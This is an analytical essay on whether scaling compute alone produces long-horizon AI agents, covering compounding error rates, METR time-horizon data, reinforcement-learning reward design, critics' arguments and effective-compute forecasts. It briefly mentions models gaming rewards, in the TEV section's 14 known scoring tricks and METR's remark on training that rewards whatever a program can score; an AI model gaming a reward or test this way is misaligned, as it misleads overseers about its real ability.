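Suppose a job has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the job, the agent finishes with probability p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Its 50% horizon, counted in steps, is the n at which pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For the 80% horizon, 0.8 replaces 0.5.

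| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When p, the chance of getting a step right, is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that went from 99 to 99.9 per cent would seem to have almost stopped improving on a test of single steps, but its horizon would be ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that horizons can grow exponentially even while returns on short tests diminish. This answers a common argument against scaling, that falling returns on loss must mean falling returns on everything else.

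However, for METR's horizon to keep doubling every 131 days, the error rate would have to halve every 131 days, and the formula doesn't show why extra compute would do that.

The formula also leaves out the repair of errors, which is part of the definition of long-horizon agency. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, the chance of a fatal error at each step is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the horizon becomes

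n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs half its mistakes has a 50% horizon of 138 steps. If it repairs nine in ten, the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. A developer can therefore greatly lengthen an agent's horizon by improving its error repair, without making the model more accurate at single steps.

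Models have become better at repairing their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, reports from a reading of failed runs that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. But the agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback on whether an action had succeeded, or when they had to seek out information. An agent can repair only the errors it can detect, so r depends on the job as well as the model.

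### One error rate does not fit the data

If every step carries the same risk of failure, the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, for every model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of this idea on METR's data, assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need. An agent then has a half-life. If it has a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a hint that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

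Later figures fit much worse. METR's original paper gives ratios of four to six for the models of that time. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. The 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. METR later raised the 50% figure slightly, and the margin of error is wide, but noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 3 and 11.

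A half-life that varies between tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose Opus 4.5 had a half-life of about 12 hours 40 minutes on 65 per cent of METR's tasks and 25 minutes on the other 35 per cent. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon would be 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon 27 minutes, as reported. The 50% horizon would depend mainly on the first group, while failures on the second would shorten the 80% horizon. METR's data don't show that there are just two groups, but METR did find that GPT-5 always solved some tasks of about two hours and always failed others, which also suggests that the half-life varies between tasks.

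A rival explanation is that agents fail less often the further they get into a task. In February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis and adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This would support the argument for scale, because an agent that got through the early steps would have a fair chance of finishing a very long task.

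But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that METR's curves cannot show this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same kind of curve, because the longest tasks an agent completes come mostly from the easy group. Ord himself had noted this possibility in 2025.

Repeated attempts at the same task carry more information. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length might always solve one half of them and never the other, in which case two attempts at a randomly chosen task will both succeed 50 per cent of the time. If it has an even chance on every task, the figure is 25 per cent. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how unequal the tasks were, and from that how the failure rate changes over the course of a task. No model showed a clearly falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data,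 the rate seemed to rise. In the revised data it seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and longer tasks may be harder for agents than one would expect from the time people need to complete them.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that failure rates rose with the number of steps, and that self-directed agents broke down in as few as sixteen. It reports an average reliability of 61 per cent per step and projects a 42 per cent success rate on eight-step jobs. An agent with 61 per cent reliability at every step would finish such a job only 2 per cent of the time, so the projection makes sense only as an average over cases with very different reliability.

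Compounding is therefore still a good reason to expect small gains to produce long horizons, but the argument applies to each kind of task separately. More scale could multiply the horizon on well-practiced programming work and do little for the jobs that agents handle badly. A research project includes both kinds of work and can fail because of either.

### An experiment with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that tests only whether a model can keep repeating an easy step without error. They gave a model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

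They tested open models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. By the compounding formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5 per cent per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

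Larger models kept going for markedly more turns, even though extra knowledge was no help in the task, and the gains did not appear to shrink as model size increased. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law because each model family had at most four sizes. A less favourable result for the scale argument is that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the errors were not independent.

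To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With a clean record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so scale had largely solved the problem of working with a long text. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning, which is close to the opposite of error recovery. Their explanation is that a network trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. They estimate that similar behaviour accounts for 20 to 48 per cent of failures in annotated runs from three more realistic agent tests.

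Reasoning before answering removed the effect. The Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before each reply were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of wrong answers as after a clean one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because these models worked out each turn afresh without looking back at their earlier answers. Telling models to check their previous totals did not reliably help, and neither did a majority vote among many quick answers that together used as much text as the reasoning.

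Written reasoning also greatly increased how long a task a model could complete. The researchers measured how many additions each model could do in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none managed more than six. Among the strongest reasoning models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the additions were independent, Gemini's accuracy would be about 99.8 per cent per addition and GPT-5's about 99.99 per cent. A short test would barely show that difference, even though GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many additions.

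These results come from a task where all the steps are alike and there is only one correct plan. The researchers regard progress on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, and the main score gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. On this task, increasing model size alone lengthened the runs but left models vulnerable to their own errors, and a different kind of training remedied that vulnerability. Spending more on that training now counts as scale, although the training itself would have counted as research in 2022.

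### The scaling-only scenario

The argument's last claim is that models are already close to long-horizon agency. This matters because, even if horizons do grow with compute, developers might run out of money before models get there. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, made the case in 2024. In his scenario, chatbots were already close to autonomous agency and to being just smart enough to help with AI research. Scaffolds had done little to improve them, and success depended on whether the underlying model could do the task. A few more years of larger training runs, which need no new ideas, might therefore be enough to make them capable of both.

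Scale only needs to produce the first autonomous researchers. Nesov expects them to make the harder discoveries quickly. A model can think perhaps a hundred times faster than a person, and developers can run many copies at once, so decades of work might take years.

One objection is that a model learns from what people have written, and few of those people were good researchers. Nesov answers that a model stores the skills of many authors at once, just as a network trained on enough players' Go games holds what all of them know. Later training can then draw on all these skills with relatively few examples. On this view, a model could become a better researcher than the typical author in its training data without a new learning method, because pretraining has already taught it the component skills.

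Go is also the best counterexample. One critic asked whether a language model trained on human games played before 2014 could beat AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. The critic expected the model to stop at about the level of strong human players, because it would be trained only to imitate them. Nesov replied that a model given far more human games of the same standard could become superhuman with a little further training. Nobody can run that experiment, because those games do not exist. There is much more text in general than there are Go games, but it is unclear whether research skill is spread through that text in pieces that a model can assemble.

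The critic also observed that prehistoric people had no internet to learn from, yet their descendants created everything on it. Nesov tentatively suggests that this took something like 100,000 years because their culture had not yet developed certain general habits of thought. Those habits are already in the data models learn from, and models could go a long way by applying them to new problems. That may be enough for much engineering and some science. One disagreement between the two camps is whether it is enough for a project that needs a new way of thinking.

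Nesov's scenario improves on the bare claim that more scale will be enough by setting a limit. He put the largest training runs of 2024 at about $100 million, and estimated that the available text, used more than once, would support runs of up to about $100 billion. If runs of that size still hadn't produced autonomous agents, even ones less capable than researchers, he expected investors to stop funding larger runs until better hardware made them cheaper. The prediction therefore covers a roughly thousandfold increase in spending per run, and it would fail if developers reached the limit without producing such agents.

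The growth in METR's horizons since then fits the claim that agency was close, but it is weaker evidence that scale closed the gap.

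## What later training added, and what critics say is missing

OpenAI's own figures fit poorly with the view that falling pretraining loss is what makes models more capable. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI essay in which Pachocki links new abilities to lower loss, includes a chart on which log-perplexity hardly moves between GPT-4, at about 0.91, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. When METR (2026) re-ran its tests in January, the first version of GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, had one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold rise at almost the same loss.

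The horizons are rough estimates, but errors in them can't account for a rise that large. GPT-4's interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes and GPT-5's from 117 to 480, so even comparing the top of the first with the bottom of the second gives a 17-fold rise. In March METR (2026) reviewed its statistics after fixing a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. Noise in the human task times used to build the scale was a bigger concern. About 80 per cent of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, which inflates the strongest models' horizons. Correcting for this might cut their 50% horizons by 30 per cent, and METR could not rule out a 60 per cent cut. Cutting GPT-5's horizon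 by 60 per cent and leaving GPT-4's unchanged would still give a 24-fold rise.

The loss figures deserve more suspicion, since the curve's shape may, as Ord suspects, be an artefact of measurement. thezvi notes that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of held-out data. The change of tokenizer after GPT-4 could also have distorted the curve, because loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more of the content and is harder to predict, so a model exactly as good as GPT-4 gets a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. A model that still scores 0.91 would have scored 0.82 on the old scale, which would mean that pretraining kept improving without the chart showing it.

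Mowshowitz takes the chart more or less at face value. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. The timing is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that AI abilities in general began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning.

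Better software around the models could also have lengthened the horizons. METR partially checked this in January, when it moved its tests to new infrastructure and ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. With the new system, the horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and from 94 to 78 for OpenAI's o3, but rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest difference is a factor of about 1.5, so a change of ordinary software does not lengthen a horizon from minutes to hours. Both systems are general-purpose, though, and a scaffold designed for one kind of job may add much more.

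### How a model practises long jobs

Most of the rise therefore seems to come from practice after pretraining. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, set out the arithmetic of group-relative policy optimization, the form of reinforcement learning that they and most recent developers of agents use. The model attempts the same task several times, say eight, and a program marks each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

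advantage = (mark − group average) / standard deviation of the group's marks

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. Training then adjusts the parameters to make every action in the passing attempts more likely and every action in the failing attempts less likely.

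One round teaches very little, since even a passing attempt contains plenty of pointless actions. Over many thousands of tasks, though, pointless actions turn up about equally in passes and fails and cancel out, while useful habits, such as running the tests before finishing, turn up more often in the passes. The method can teach error repair this way without anyone writing down how to do it, because attempts in which the model notices a wrong turn and goes back tend to pass more often than those in which it presses on.

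Long tasks are hard to learn from because all eight attempts in a group often fail. Every mark is then zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model passes with probability p, this happens to a share (1 − p)⁸ of groups, which is 66 per cent when p is 5 per cent and 92 per cent when p is 1 per cent. An agent with a constant half-life of one hour would pass a four-hour task 6 per cent of the time and learn nothing from 60 per cent of its groups. On an eight-hour task, it would learn nothing from 97 per cent. A model can therefore learn efficiently from tasks near its present horizon but hardly at all from tasks far beyond it. Even when one attempt passes, the group gives poor guidance, because an attempt that failed at the last step gets the same negative advantage as one that never started properly.

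Suitable tasks are also scarce. Hu and colleagues compared six earlier collections of 1,700 to 50,000 training tasks each. In the five where they could time an agent, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash took a median of half a minute to two minutes per attempt, depending on the collection. Long tasks existed only as tests, in sets of tens to a few hundred, and each had taken experts weeks to write. In 2025 Epoch AI named a shortage of good reinforcement learning tasks as one possible limit on the growth of training compute.

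Long attempts provide little feedback for the computation they use. Pretraining gets a correction from every token, whereas eight attempts of 85,000 tokens each yield only eight pass-or-fail marks from 680,000 tokens. Long attempts also slow training down, since a thousand consecutive rounds of ten-hour attempts would take nearly 14 months. Developers can avoid the wait by training on attempts that an older version of the model produced, but the model collapses if those attempts are too old, unless the developers apply a statistical correction for their age. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) report reproducing this result at two model sizes.

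Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found the same difficulty in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers. A single reward at the end of a task provides less and less information for training as tasks get longer, so researchers create signals for the intermediate steps.

### Four attempts to train for length

Four experiments from 2026 addressed these problems with open models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Three rely mainly on imitation, which means training a model to reproduce records of long jobs that went well. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) takes its jobs from the history of real software projects. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, built TerminalHorizon, a system that writes long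 tasks for an agent working at a computer's command line. The fourth, by Hu and colleagues, kept reinforcement learning and changed the reward.

| Experiment | Model trained | Training material | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* | Agents-A1, 35 billion parameters | Records averaging 45,000 tokens | Ahead of trillion-parameter models on five of eight tests |
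| *daVinci-Agency* | GLM-4.6 | 239 records averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls | 47% relative gain on Toolathlon, a test of tool use |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B, 27 billion parameters | 2,852 records averaging 53 turns | 14% gain on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion parameters | 1,170 tasks with marks for progress | 65% relative gain in tasks solved within five tries |

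The Shanghai team first trained Agents-A1 on records from all its fields at once. It then trained a separate teacher model for each field, some of them with reinforcement learning, and finally trained one small model to match whichever teacher suited the task. The small model overtook Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-pro. This is weaker evidence against the importance of size than it appears, because the records of long web searches came from runs by stronger models, so the small model partly learned what larger ones could already do. Some of the five tests it won, such as one on following instructions and one on olympiad science problems, also have little to do with long tasks. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the team describes Agents-A1 as competitive and does not count it among the leaders.

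*daVinci-Agency* builds its training examples from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared software. The team chose nine large projects and linked together up to five pull requests that built on or repaired one another. GLM-4.6 then had to make the changes in order, working from its own earlier code, so a mistake in the second change could still be there in the fourth. GLM-4.6 also compared each result with the human programmers' version, gave feedback for up to three more tries, and discarded anything that scored below 0.8. Training on the 239 examples that remained gave a score 148 per cent higher than training on 66,000 samples from another source. At least at this scale, the structure of the examples mattered far more than their number.

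Zou and colleagues found that machine-written tasks are often shorter than they look. In one example, the agent is supposed to write a core function that the files already contain, so it only has to change a constant. TerminalHorizon therefore gives each draft task to an agent that had no part in writing it, checks for work the agent could skip, and rebuilds the task to require that work. It then adds requirements that depend on the earlier results. The finished tasks take an agent 53 turns on average, compared with 4 to 16 for tasks in nine other collections.

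The team also gave its trained model open research tasks, with 12 hours for each. The model continued experimenting after its first solution and kept the changes that worked. There were too few of these case studies to estimate a success rate.

Hu and colleagues dealt with the groups in which every attempt fails. They generate a task backwards, starting from a correct answer such as a clean set of a shop's sales records. A program damages the records in known ways, by duplicating some and scrambling others, and the agent has to repair them. Because the undamaged version still exists, the trainer can grade the half-finished work at any moment and give a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. The reward for an attempt is

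reward = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end

A pass earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so the model always scores higher by finishing a task than by doing part of it. A stage earns no more credit than the lowest-scoring stage it depends on. The team rejected any task where a model could score above zero by using one of 14 known tricks.

In one group of eight attempts, two submitted incomplete work, five reached the 65,000-token limit, and one finished the job but never submitted it. Pass/fail grading would have given all eight a zero. Grading by progress gave the attempts different rewards, so the model could learn from the ones that got furthest.

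The trained model, TEV-27B, solved 28 per cent of the computing and mathematics tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam within five tries, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, the team had aimed its training tasks at the fields this exam covers. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap, because a training signal and a test that share one idea of progress can be wrong in the same way. Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 provide better evidence because the team did not train for them. On the parts it used, first-try success rose by 56 and 150 per cent. The training tasks are still short compared with a research project, as Gemini 3.6 Flash spends a median of 12 minutes on one.

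### Scale, research or elicitation

Pachocki would call most of this elicitation, and *daVinci-Agency* is the best example for that label. Its 239 records total about 20 million tokens, roughly 1/15,000 of the text GPT-3 trained on, and GLM-4.6 wrote all of them itself. That is hardly enough to teach a large model a new skill. More plausibly, GLM-4.6 could already work through five linked changes some of the time, and the training made it do so more often.

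The progress reward counts as research rather than scaling, because more chips alone would not have turned a pass-or-fail reward into one that gives partial credit. It was not a breakthrough, since Hu's team adapted a technique from 1999 and mainly contributed a way to know the correct intermediate states. Once someone has written the programs that generate the tasks, they can produce new tasks from new random seeds without calling a model, and compute becomes the limit. The same recipe worked on a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which then trailed only Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on part of Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the missing ingredients are all this modest, needing them weakens the case for scaling only a little.

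Nesov, whose scaling scenario predates most of this work, has come to think that reinforcement learning does more than elicit skills a model already has. By early 2026 he judged it probably sufficient to train deep skills in hard subjects. He cited DeepSeek-V3, a fairly small model that could reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad with such training, and the fact that language models had begun to solve open technical problems. He added that the resulting skills are uneven, with weaknesses close to strengths, which makes them less useful than the strongest results suggest.

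If later training only draws out abilities that pretraining created, horizons should stop growing once developers have drawn them all out, and would need a lower loss to start growing again. If it builds new skills, horizons can keep growing at a constant loss for as long as developers can add tasks and compute. The long flat stretch of OpenAI's curve fits both accounts, because GPT-4 may already have had the ability to do tasks lasting hours, or reinforcement learning may have created it. OpenAI could find out by giving the original GPT-4 the training that its models get now. A horizon of several hours would favour the first account, while one that stayed near a few minutes would mean that something besides later training had improved. OpenAI's models since GPT-5.3 can't answer the question, because the loss began to fall again just as the training improved.

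*METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year. Even if reinforcement learning builds skills, that rate may not last, because reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising so fast.

### Whether training teaches agency at all

The sceptical essay *A Bear Case* prompted a debate in early 2025 over whether language models learn agency from their training at all. Its author thought not, mainly because nobody had managed to elicit it. Asking models to think step by step had raised their scores on reasoning tests at once, long before anyone trained them to reason, but no phrase or trick had done the same for agency. He added that if agency grew with scale, it should have appeared by GPT-4, given how far GPT-3 had advanced over GPT-2, but GPT-4 turned out to be a sharper version of GPT-3.5. He put the chance that the next simple trick would work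 at about 20 per cent.

Nesov disputed the comparison. In his view, prompting never brought out real long reasoning, in which a model searches through possibilities, abandons dead ends and avoids similar ones. Telling a model to keep thinking soon stopped helping. The ability became visible only after reinforcement learning, and other researchers could then bring it out of a model with about 1,000 worked examples. Agency might likewise already be present but need training that shows what it looks like. A model might have to be several generations larger before the ability appeared unprompted, even if 1,000 good examples could bring it out today.

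His reply is weak in that no failed attempt at elicitation could count against it. But it did imply that modest sets of long examples would one day produce behaviour that prompting could not, and two of the 2026 experiments, which used 239 and 2,852 records, fit that prediction. Horizons also rose from about one hour to at least sixteen within about fifteen months of the exchange. The evidence so far has gone against the sceptic's expectation that agency should appear by itself or not at all. The sceptic's own standard, that a model should stay on target as a task outgrows memorised patterns, is harder to test. Hu's model improved on tests it had not trained for, but those were still computer tasks whose completion could be checked.

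METR's results show that gains can be uneven. Without the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the difference to a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent must maximize a measurable result. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can sway the estimate. Large gains on such tasks are also what one would expect from training that rewards whatever a program can score. Models also still fail some tasks that should be trivial. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, to more than two hours.

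In mid-2025 another critic argued that models could match graduate students on many questions of knowledge and reasoning but still did badly at some everyday tasks. Claude had made wildly bad decisions when it ran a small vending-machine business, and no language model had finished the children's game Pokémon without software that people adjusted along the way. He suspected that the more agency a task needs, the more slowly models improve at it, and that serious research needs a lot of it. Others answered that poor vision explained much of the Pokémon result and that developers had barely begun to train models on such tasks. Nesov pointed out that reinforcement learning with tools had only started to work in late 2024. He expected the 2026 models to give a first reasonable idea of its limits and the 2027 models a clear one.

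Unlike most people in this debate, the critic named a result that would change his mind, a horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. Models passed that mark in the spring of 2026 by METR's measure, but not by the record of real work inside OpenAI, where the October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The disagreement is now about what counts as realistic. The gap between the two measures is the best evidence the sceptics have left, though it may come partly from how well OpenAI's staff know their own code.

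### Original thinking

Other critics accept that models may learn to finish long jobs but deny that they can have new ideas. The more careful ones distinguish three ways of going beyond what one has seen. Interpolation fills in between known cases, extrapolation continues a pattern past them, and hyperpolation moves in a direction along which the known cases do not vary at all, as when someone who has only ever seen flat maps has to think of height. These critics argue that language models manage the first two but fail at the third, and that more scale won't help because the data don't vary in the needed direction. Opponents reply that hyperpolation is rare and difficult for humans too, so models' difficulty with it doesn't show that the method is broken.

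Models have now produced work on the level of a research contribution. In mid-2025 the critic who cited the vending machine could still write that they had not, apart from a few borderline cases. As the last section described, OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics, which people capable of original work had failed to solve, once the company switched to a model with a lower loss. Pachocki, who used to work in mathematics and nearby fields, recalls seeing answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

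A narrower version of the criticism remains. People had already posed the open problems and thought them worth solving, and mathematical results can be checked, which reinforcement learning needs. Work whose value is a matter of judgement cannot be checked in the same way, and the models did worse at it in METR's November tests. Pachocki concedes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that the field has often missed simple insights for years. He adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of pretraining for OpenAI's most recent models. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether those were new ideas or good combinations of old ones, but the answer may not matter much for automating research, since many useful advances in the field are such combinations.

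### Learning on the job

Critics most often say that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep changing their parameters through experience after training ends. A person who spends six months on a project gets better at the work. A language model's parameters stay frozen after release, so it would finish the same project with more notes but the same parameters. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues that imitating the output of people who learn continually does not give a model their ability to do so. He also believes that developers can't turn their later training into real continual learning, though his argument doesn't depend on this. If he is right, the missing piece may be a new architecture, and nobody can predict from chip sales when it will arrive.

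One answer is that models stopped being pure imitators when developers began training them with reinforcement learning. Their parameters change with experience during that stage, and the developer then chooses to freeze them. On this account, the obstacle to further learning is largely commercial. If a company let its copy of a model learn on the job, that copy would become different from everyone else's, and the company would have to start over when the next model came out a few months later. Developers may also see no reason to look hard for another approach while scaling still works, and could all start looking at once if it stopped working.

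The critics reply that a model able to learn after release might still learn too slowly to be useful. If it needed a hundred times as many examples as a person, it would take 500 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn a procedure that a colleague picks up after five or ten, and no one would bother teaching it. Present training does need very large numbers of attempts, so continuing it after release would not by itself produce a useful learner. But the critics sometimes overstate what follows, because a model that can't learn quickly could still do a great deal of routine research if enough of the work resembles what it practised.

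How much a long project depends on changing the model's parameters is partly an empirical question. Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often confuse. Long context is how much text the model can take in at once, long horizon is how many dependent steps the task needs, and long-term memory is whether something known at one step is still available to the whole system many steps or sessions later. A short-context model can therefore get through a long task if its scaffold, the software around it, keeps good notes. Chen and colleagues think the scaffold is often the real limit, but they list as an open problem how much of an agent's long-horizon ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

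Nijkamp and his colleagues at the software company Salesforce ran the most detailed test of notes as a substitute for learning. Over ten days, with a person checking in once a day, their agent reproduced another team's finding about training on outdated attempts. Each session chose how long to wait before a timer started the next one. The new session read a short file on the state of the project, applied rules written in advance, decided what to do and had to update the file before closing. Other files summarised the work over longer and shorter periods, and the main session never read more than 40 lines of any log. Cheaper models did most of the work, and a stronger one took over a task only after two failed reviews.

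The main session woke 211 times and lost its working context 47 times, and each time it resumed work from the files. The system's behavior changed between the start and the end, even though none of the models' parameters did. Early on, for example, a worker session watching a training run quit before the run finished, which left expensive machines idle. The agent added a rule against this to every later set of instructions. When another worker quit early, the rule became software that prevented such sessions from doing so, and the problem did not return. In another case, the main session ranked six guesses about why a model was training slowly, sent a worker new directions every half hour, and cut the time per step from 958 seconds to 180.

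Nijkamp and colleagues call this an existence proof, and it is a single campaign. The agent was also reproducing a published result, so it had an answer to aim at. It referred 25 questions to the person in charge, nine of which only a person was allowed to decide. People had designed the system of files and rules. The agent gathered knowledge that can be stated in a sentence. Much of research taste, such as a feel for which odd result is worth a week of work, may be impossible to state that briefly, and an agent that starts each day with only a page of notes may never acquire it.

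Nijkamp and colleagues propose their files as the baseline for continual learning, so a method that updates parameters during a project would have to preserve more of the project across resets than written notes do. They also argue that such a method should come second, because an agent has to keep running without forgetting before it can usefully learn from its work.

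## How research changes the compute needed

The gains in long-horizon ability since 2024 depended on new training methods as well as more compute, and most of those methods were modest. This fits a position between the two camps, that scale can produce long-horizon agency but research determines how much compute it takes.

### Effective compute and the threshold

Forecasters who think this way combine compute and research in one number, effective compute:

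E = C × A

C is physical compute, the number of operations in a training run. A is algorithmic efficiency, which is 1 for the methods of some reference year and 3 for methods that reach the same ability with a third of the operations. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations with A = 3 therefore has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and concluded that a good model of AI progress should include both.

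Suppose that models acquire long-horizon agency once E reaches a threshold, E*. If C grows by a factor c each year and A by a factor a, the wait in years is

t = ln(E* / E) / ln(c × a)

The table applies this to a threshold 1,000 times above the effective compute of present models.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | None | 6.3 |
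| 3-fold | 3-fold | 3.1 |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 2.4 |
| None | 6-fold | 3.9 |

Research that improves efficiency sixfold a year cuts the wait by nearly four years. It also makes the wait depend less on the threshold E*, which nobody knows. Each extra factor of ten in E* adds 2.1 years if only compute grows, but about ten months if efficiency also grows sixfold a year.

People who think scale alone is enough expect C to reach the threshold within budgets that companies can afford, while people who think an ingredient is missing believe present methods have no threshold. In practice, believing there is no threshold is hard to distinguish from believing it is very high. One sceptic argues that language models solve a problem by finding the closest template they have stored and filling in the details, whereas people build a fresh model of the problem. He accepts that a large enough store of templates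 would eventually make models as reliable as people, but thinks the compute needed would be ruinously expensive. If old methods need 10⁴⁰ operations and a new idea brings that down to 10²⁷, a forecaster who calls the idea a missing ingredient will predict the same date as one who calls it a huge rise in A.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Developers usually change their methods and their compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell which improved a model. To separate the two, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for models that share a method but differ in compute. They first used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, the technique behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

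They then took three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes, trained with the same algorithms and data, so the differences within a generation show what compute alone buys. They fitted the line

ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of the methods. On average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. With k fixed, the researchers calculated b for each leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore divides the compute needed for a given ability by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Since the ability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year in total, better methods account for slightly more than half of the gain on these figures, and larger training runs for the rest.

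The sixfold figure is very uncertain because the value of k is uncertain. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12. A lower k means compute adds less ability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The estimated improvement is therefore fourfold a year with the Llama 2 value and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 value. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The thousandfold gap in the example would close in 6.3 years with no improvement and in 1.4 years with fiftyfold improvement. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

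The same scale allows a rough estimate of E* for long tasks. Ho and colleagues found that ability predicts METR's time horizons fairly well:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

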